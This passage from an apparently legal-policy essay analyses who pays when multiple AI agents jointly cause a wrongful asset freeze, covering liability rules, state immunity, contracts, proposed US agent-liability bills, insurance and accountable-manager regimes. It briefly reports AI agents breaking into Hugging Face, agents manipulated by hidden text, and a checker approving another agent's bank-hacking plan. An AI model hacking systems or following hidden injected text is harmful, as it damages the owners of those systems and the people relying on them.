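Suppose instead that A may hire its own checkers on an online market and picks C for one list because C is the cheapest. Nobody at the ministry has heard of C's developer. Srinivasan's question about the assembler is now a real one. Her point about authorisation is weaker, because somebody at the ministry gave A permission to hire checkers and either set limits on its choice or failed to. The law already deals with builders who hire subcontractors the homeowner has never met, and a ministry should not be able to escape a public duty by letting software choose its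 contractors. Her point about evidence is the strongest. If C has left no record and nobody can trace its developer, the baker cannot sue that developer and the court cannot tell what C contributed.

Srinivasan also says that California's ban on the autonomy defence does not specify which company it binds when three companies' systems interact. That seems mistaken, because the section covers any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused the harm, so it binds each company with respect to its own system. She is right that it does not set out how a court should divide the loss between them. There may also be a loophole, since B's developer neither built nor used C and might still argue that C autonomously caused the freeze.

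Recent rules assume a single system less often than Srinivasan suggests. Colorado's act refers to developers in the plural and includes makers of components, while the European product directive covers connected products and joint liability. Forkast, a news site, reports that the EU's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a system of several agents as one AI system when deciding whether it is high-risk. That partly supports her, since regulators recognised the separate agents but still treated them as one system. This could help the baker, because if the three systems count as one, that system needs a provider, and the best candidate is the ministry that combined them and put them into service.

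To solve the problem of evidence, Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents and an identity standard that links each agent to its developer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that a US Senate bill, S. 5051, would similarly have NIST, the American standards agency, identify or develop protocols for verifying an agent's identity and actions. The firm still expects disputes over liability, for instance when an agent misunderstands an ambiguous instruction or somebody manipulates it with hidden text.

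Logs and identities would cost little compared with the losses they could help to trace, though investigators could not tell from a log that two developers had used similar training data. Srinivasan also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability. One option she suggests is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would encourage A's developer to make A choose reliable checkers. But it could let a ministry escape responsibility after telling A to choose the cheapest ones, so the presumption should instead apply to whoever set the terms on which A hires checkers.

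### When the defendant is a ministry

The ministry has more defences than a company that froze the baker's money would have, because states are often immune from claims for damages unless they have consented to them. The United States has consented to many claims through the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees. The Act does not allow suits over discretionary policy decisions or the negligence of independent contractors. An American court might well regard the choice to adopt three checkers as discretionary, and the checkers' developers are contractors.

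If the ministry were immune from suit, the baker would receive only $30,000 of the $100,000 under proportionate liability, from the developers of A and C. Under joint and several liability, she could still receive all of it, but those two companies would have to pay. If they divided it in proportion to their fault, A's developer would pay $66,667 and C's $33,333, although the court had assigned them only 30% of the fault between them. Joint and several liability protects the baker when one developer is insolvent, but it is much harsher on the other developers when the party most at fault is a state that nobody can sue.

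The developers might claim some protection as well. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The case concerned a helicopter, and courts disagree about how far the defence extends beyond military equipment. If the defence covered checkers, a ministry that wrote bad specifications might protect both itself and its suppliers from liability.

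The baker can also ask a court to review the freeze. If the court finds the freeze unlawful, it can set it aside without deciding who was to blame, so she can get her account back without proving which system made the mistake. But judicial review usually brings no compensation for what she lost while the account was frozen.

In Europe, a ministry would also have to give reasons that hold up in court. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled an order freezing the funds of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, partly because the authorities had never told him the evidence against him. When his case returned in 2013, the court required that at least one of the stated reasons be specific, rest on evidence and be enough to justify the freeze. A ministry that could not explain why the baker was a suspect would therefore lose, even if all three systems agreed that she was. This means courts can hold a ministry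 answerable even if they cannot examine how its software works.

Such cases occasionally lead to payment. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that the EU had wrongly placed on a sanctions list, received €50,000 for the harm to its reputation. The judges rejected its much larger claim for financial losses because the company had not proved them, so the baker would need good records of the orders she lost.

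The ring's victims could ask a court to review the ministry's refusal to act, but courts are generally reluctant to order a government to use its powers against somebody. The victims could normally expect, at most, an order to reconsider the case. By then the ring would probably have moved the money, and if the ministry put the same file through the same checkers, it might get the same refusal.

### Contracts that move the bill

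The parties can agree by contract to divide a loss differently from how a court would. Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed major AI provider whose updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. If all three developers' contracts with the ministry contained such a term and courts enforced it, the ministry would pay the baker the full $100,000 and recover nothing, even from a careless developer.

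The baker keeps her rights because she never signed the term. She can still sue B's developer, which would then ask the ministry for reimbursement if the contract also promises this. But the term weakens the developers' incentive to take care, because the ministry bears the cost of errors that only the developers can correct. A ministry should therefore accept such a term only at a much lower price, or from a developer that has opened its system to joint tests.

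Legislators limit these terms in narrow areas. Colorado's legislature made void any contract between a developer and a deployer that protects either from paying damages for its own part in discrimination, but developers can still be protected for uses they did not intend. The European Union forbids manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person under product liability law. Neither rule would stop the ministry from agreeing to bear all of the baker's financial loss.

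### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The US Congress has not yet passed a statute on liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

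- **Operators:** the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent which recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers:** a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.
- **Enforcement:** the federal attorney general and those of the states could sue to stop violations.

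The provision on developers is the more important change. Dickinson Wright notes that laws against hacking generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill would instead require only that the developer had reason to know the agent could hack and that the safeguards were inadequate. This resembles the standard Thompson applies to officials who plead ignorance.

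The bill would not help the baker, because the ministry had authority to send the banks its list and no one hacked anything. Her experience would still be much like the example Hawley gave at a hearing the day before, of an agent that shuts down a bank "so that folks can't get their money", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. The bill is also a poor fit for cases where one system fails to block another. If C approved another agent's plan to break into a bank, C's developer could say that its own system had hacked nobody. A court would then have to decide whether safeguards against hacking include a duty to stop other companies' agents.

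Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced the bill. Congress had not passed it by late November 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, suggest that states may move faster.

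Other federal proposals cover more than hacking. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims against AI companies (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A House Democrat circulated a draft on 7 October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). For the baker, much would depend on whether such a law covered purely financial losses.

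### Entities, insurance and named managers

Reformers have also proposed arrangements that would not require tracing the mistake to one company. These arrangements differ in who would pay the baker and who would take the blame.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who is blamed | Failure to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal entity for each AI system | The entity, up to its assets | The entity, at least in name | Covered if the entity owes a duty to people on the lists |
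| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, and its customers through premiums | Possibly nobody | Covered if the statute or policy includes wrongful approvals |
| A named accountable manager | The ministry or a developer, while the manager risks a fine | The manager, if careless | Covered if supervising the checkers is part of the job |

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for any damage they caused. A legislature could apply the idea to the ministry by making each checker a legal person with its own bank account. The baker could then sue C itself, as she could sue a company, without having to establish who had trained it or whether it was a moral agent.

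Developers might use the entities to limit their losses. If C's developer put only $20,000 into the entity and a court ordered the entity to pay $100,000, the baker would lose the other $80,000 while the developer kept the profits from selling C. Blaming the entity would also achieve little, because C's developer decides how C behaves. An entity would be more useful for an agent whose owner has died or disappeared, as long as somebody had already made the entity hold enough money or insurance. In 2020, the Parliament abandoned the idea and declared that AI systems need no legal personality. It asked instead for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, joint and several liability when there is more than one operator, and compulsory insurance.

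Insurance would have solved the baker's problem with the insolvent developer. It could also encourage testing. If 100 wrongful lists reach the checkers each year and 5% get through, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. If only 1% get through, it is $100,000. An insurer that sees the results of a joint test can base each ministry's premium on them, and a ministry that refuses to run one will pay more.

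But ordinary liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable. If no court recognises the baker's claim, the insurer owes her nothing. A fund that compensated everyone on a wrongful list without proof of fault would avoid this. It could also compensate the ring's victims if the statute included wrongful refusals, although deciding which refusals were wrongful would be harder than establishing that somebody had broken no law. Insurers also depend on claims arriving fairly independently, and a blind spot shared by several models could produce hundreds of claims in the same week from every institution that uses them. Insurers would probably cap what they pay, and the state would have to cover the rest.

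A fund or an insurer gives the baker nobody to blame. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is designed to make sure there is somebody to blame. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

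In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not access their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had failed to ensure TSB properly supervised the supplier responsible for the move and its subcontractors. TSB itself paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

The ministry could have a similar post, whose holder would have to see the results of joint tests and keep both wrongful freezes and wrongful refusals below stated limits. It would be no excuse that three companies had each tested their own system, just as Abarca could not rely entirely on a supplier's assurances. The post would also make clear beforehand which precautions a manager must take. A lawsuit after the event does not do this, even when it names an individual, as Dickinson Wright notes Florida's attorney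 general did in suing Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI.

For the regime to work in government, somebody outside the ministry would have to enforce it, since ministers might prefer to protect a loyal official or sacrifice an inconvenient one. Penalties would also have to apply to officials after they leave, which was not possible in the Robodebt case. The manager would need the power to suspend the freezes and replace a checker, or her post would become another moral crumple zone.
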